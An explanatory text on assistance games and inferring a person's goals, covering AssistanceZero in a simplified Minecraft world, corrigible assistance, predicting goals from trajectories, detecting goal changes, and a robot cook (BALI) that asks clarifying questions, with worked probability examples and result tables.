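The BASALT agents and SIMA received their goals in words. An assistant that joins someone who is already building has no such instruction, and it can't wait until the goal is certain, because by then little may be left to do.

Researchers model this situation as an *assistance game*. A person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by these parts:

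- a set of states, and the chances of moving between them
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- a set Θ of possible goals, and a probability distribution over starting states and goals
- a shared reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the assistant's action and the goal θ
- a discount factor γ

The person's policy, πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), depends on the goal. The assistant's policy, πᴿ(aᴿ | h), depends only on the history h of states and actions. The pair aims for the highest expected return:

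J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

In an assistance game, the assistant values each action by its average reward across every goal the person might have, weighted by probability. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually returns one reward function, which a planner then maximises as if it were certain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a Minecraft player is building a hut and a 40% chance that it is a wall. Adding a roof is worth 1 if it is a hut and −3 if it is a wall, because the player would have to take the roof down. A planner given only the hut reward adds the roof. Averaged over both goals, the roof is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the assistant does better to wait or help with something else.

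IRL also usually assumes that people act as if they were alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can leave a person unable to correct a robot. Two blocks are stacked, and the person and then the robot will each add one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot initially gives A a probability of only 20%. The person puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone building B alone would do the same half the time, so its probability for A rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had put the first block on top, the robot would have added the side block and also completed B. The same happens whenever the initial probability of A is below a third.

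In an assistance game, the robot can account for the person's attempts to guide it. Someone who wanted B could have shown this by starting with the top, so the robot can interpret starting with the side as a signal for A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a robot using this reasoning can complete either shape, whatever its initial belief. However, a person who wants B will now get the wrong shape if they start with the side without thinking about how the robot will interpret it.

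Finding the best strategies exactly is usually too hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games. Their average value approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint strategy's value, and the paper proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, but it works in a much larger world than earlier assistance games used.

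### Planning with a predicted house

That world is a simplified Minecraft with 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (including air). Both players can move, place blocks and break them. The goal is a complete arrangement of blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The houses come from CraftAssist, a far smaller collection for which people built any house they liked. The researchers shrank some of the larger houses to fit and kept a separate set for testing.

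The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks that still need placing or breaking. A correct change earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1. The assistant uses a neural network with a memory, which takes in the history and produces four things:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the future return
- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house
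- a probability for each action the person might take next

The assistant then plans by tree search, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess and Go. It simulates one of its actions, draws a likely response from its predictions about the person, and works out the resulting state. The reward depends on the hidden house, so the assistant averages the reward over the houses it considers possible. It repeats this for many imagined futures and favours the action the search tried most often. Training brings the network's action probabilities closer to the search results and its other predictions closer to what happened.

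Separating prediction from planning helped a lot. With the same simulated person, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without these steps, at first learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and doing nothing earned more reward. After extensive adjustments it built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Turning off the search after training didn't change AssistanceZero's result, so planning helped mainly by improving the network's training.

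### Helping with part of a house

The assistant can start before it knows what the whole house looks like because the reward counts blocks one at a time. To decide whether to place a block, it mainly needs the probability that the block belongs there. Suppose a correct block earns 1, a wrong block loses 1, and four houses are equally likely, with the same front wall but completely different roofs. A block in the wall is certain to be right, so its expected reward is 1. A block from any one roof has a 25% chance of being right, so its expected reward is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The assistant should therefore build the wall and leave the roof until it knows more.

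In one session, the assistant watched a person outline the foundation and then dug it out. Digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the rest of the house, while adding decorations requires much more. How sure the assistant must be before placing a block also depends on the reward. If a misplaced block annoyed the person three times as much as a correct one helped, the assistant would need to be more than 75% sure instead of 50%.

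The network updates its predictions after every action, so a change to one block can alter its predictions for others. When the assistant built some walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

### Simulated builders and real ones

Training took about eight million steps, far too many for people to play, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player assisted. A behavioural clone of these people typically assigned a probability of 15% to the action a person took next, but it built too slowly. A model close to Boltzmann-rational typically assigned the same actions about 0.0005% and built much faster than people do. The researchers therefore combined the clone with tree search. The combined model predicted people's actions almost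 as well as the clone did and built at roughly their speed. Assistants trained with the purely reward-based models of people did worst, which suggests that IRL methods relying on similar assumptions may also have problems.

They compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One was a clone of 10,000 simulated building sessions with the target house hidden, so it added whatever a builder would probably do next. The other started from this clone and trained further on the recordings of the human assistant. These are the results with the simulated person:

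| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Clone of builders | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Clone with further training on a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero had an advantage here because it had trained with the same simulated person. The second clone learned from only nine recordings of a person helping.

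In a fairer test, 16 people each completed a practice round and then built the same house alone, with the second clone, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the clone 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. However, the game showed participants the house to build as a see-through blueprint, so the study tested how well the assistant inferred an assigned goal rather than one they had chosen.

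### How soon a goal becomes clear

*MindZero* (2026) tests assistants in a block-building grid world. It notes that slow inference limits how much they can help, but that committing early to a wrong goal can incur a large penalty.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately a neural network could predict where simulated pedestrians were going as it saw more of their path. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences among 24 destinations, might wrongly believe that some were closed, and took a nearly shortest path to one destination per trip. The network also saw some of the same pedestrian's other trips. It named the right destination 14% of the time after a tenth of the path, 36% after half and 59% after nine tenths. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

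A better model of the walkers helped mainly near the end of the path. A Bayesian method assumed, as the simulator did, that walkers take nearly shortest paths. It predicted the right destination 35% of the time at the halfway point, 68% after nine tenths of the path and 93% after all of it. An assistant that had to choose one destination at the halfway point would be wrong nearly two thirds of the time, even with walkers who never changed their minds. Real players who wander would probably be harder to predict, and because they have no destination, there is no halfway point at which to measure accuracy.

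### Goals that change or are missing from the list

In AssistanceZero's training, each simulated person had one fixed house to finish per episode. If a real player decided halfway through to turn the house into a tower, the assistant would have to treat the new blocks as evidence about what the player had wanted all along. If a player stacked dirt with no plan, the assistant might build an unwanted house. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test either case. Their assistant did help with houses it had never seen, but a bridge would resemble its training data much less.

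A program that infers a player's goal from a short list can become confident in a wrong answer when the real goal isn't on the list. Suppose the list contains only a hut and a wall, and the player is building a bridge. If each new block is twice as likely for a wall as for a hut, ten blocks will take the program from even odds to 99.9% confidence in the wall. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals on the list, so more evidence doesn't reveal that they are all wrong.

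Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, address this for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. A language model keeps proposing new goals that suit the scene, such as opening the oven. The program works out how the arm would move towards each goal and gives more weight to goals whose movements match the person's. If the person's movement points away from the movement needed for every goal, the robot stops helping and the language model uses this information when it next proposes goals. Even when the program assigns a goal a probability above 80%, the robot contributes only a tenth of the movement, so the person can easily override it.

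Of 12 participants, 11 preferred this system to direct control and to two other assistants. With it, they completed tasks about as quickly and as often as with direct control, but spent less time using the joystick. The check can still miss an unlisted goal. If the cup is unlisted and sits next to a listed sponge, someone reaching for the cup moves much like someone reaching for the sponge, so the robot may help them reach the sponge instead.

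Assistants need a different check to detect when a person changes goals. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot with 30 recipes that tracks which of a cook's past actions could belong to the same recipe. When a new action doesn't fit, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then looks for earlier actions that fit the new goal, giving priority to those that many recipes share. In a demonstration, one of the researchers switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait, and the robot detected the switch when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. In simulations of 870 pairs of recipes, this method identified the new goal sooner than one that updates its estimate of the goal from recent actions.

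The robot can't detect a switch while the old and new recipes share the same next steps. It also always looks for another recipe on its list, so it can't represent a cook who has stopped. The newer *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) is even more restrictive, since it assumes that people make no mistakes and never change the task.

### Asking the person

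An assistant can also ask about the person's goal, which may settle questions that behaviour alone can't. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) combines actions and dialogue in a method called BALI, again for cooking. The person starts with a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy", and then takes turns with the robot. After each action, a language model summarises what has happened, lists dishes the person might be making, and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. It drops dishes that no longer fit and adds new ones, so nobody has to supply a list of possible dishes in advance.

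The robot asks a question when its uncertainty is high compared with the cost of interrupting:

−Σ_g p(g) log p(g) > C(t) log n

The left side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, and n is the number of candidate dishes. The cost C(t) is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. If four dishes are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four dishes. With C at 0.5, the threshold is 1 bit, so the robot asks. If one dish has a probability of 85% and the others have 5% each, the entropy is 0.85 bits, so the robot doesn't ask.

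The robot then chooses the question that should reduce the entropy most. If two of the four equally likely dishes are warm and two are chilled, asking "warm or chilled?" reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1. Asking whether the dish contains fruit doesn't reduce it if all four do. The robot uses the answer to update the scores and adds it to the summary. One weakness is that the robot decides whether to ask before calculating how informative its best question will be.

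Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated interactions, in which a simulated cook followed one of 30 recipes without making mistakes or changing the goal. The robot did not have the list of recipes:

| Method | Top guess correct | Correct dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only | 56.7% | 89.8% | 13.4 |
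| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions and a larger model | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was hardly better than the language model's, yet the robot wasted far fewer steps. This is probably because BALI scores each action by how useful it is across all the candidate dishes. It can fetch fruit before inferring whether the person wants oatmeal or a parfait, much as AssistanceZero can build a wall before inferring what the roof will look like.

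The robot asked only about two questions per interaction, and they mainly improved its top guess. The reported timing of the last wrong guess is puzzling, though. With questions, it supposedly came 6% to 7% of the way through the interaction, but then the robot would have been right at least 93% of the time, and the reported figure is 75% to 79%.

Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot, in three trials with members of their research group. In one, the vegetables on the table suited several dishes, so the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl. The person answered "The bowl", which suggested a salad. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to process each step, which would be slow for a game.

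An assistant could ask the Minecraft player about the four blocks of dirt in the same way. But if it asked "flat roof or sloping roof?", it would be assuming that the player is making a building. A player with no plan might pick one just to be agreeable, and the assistant would then count the answer as evidence that the player is building a hut.
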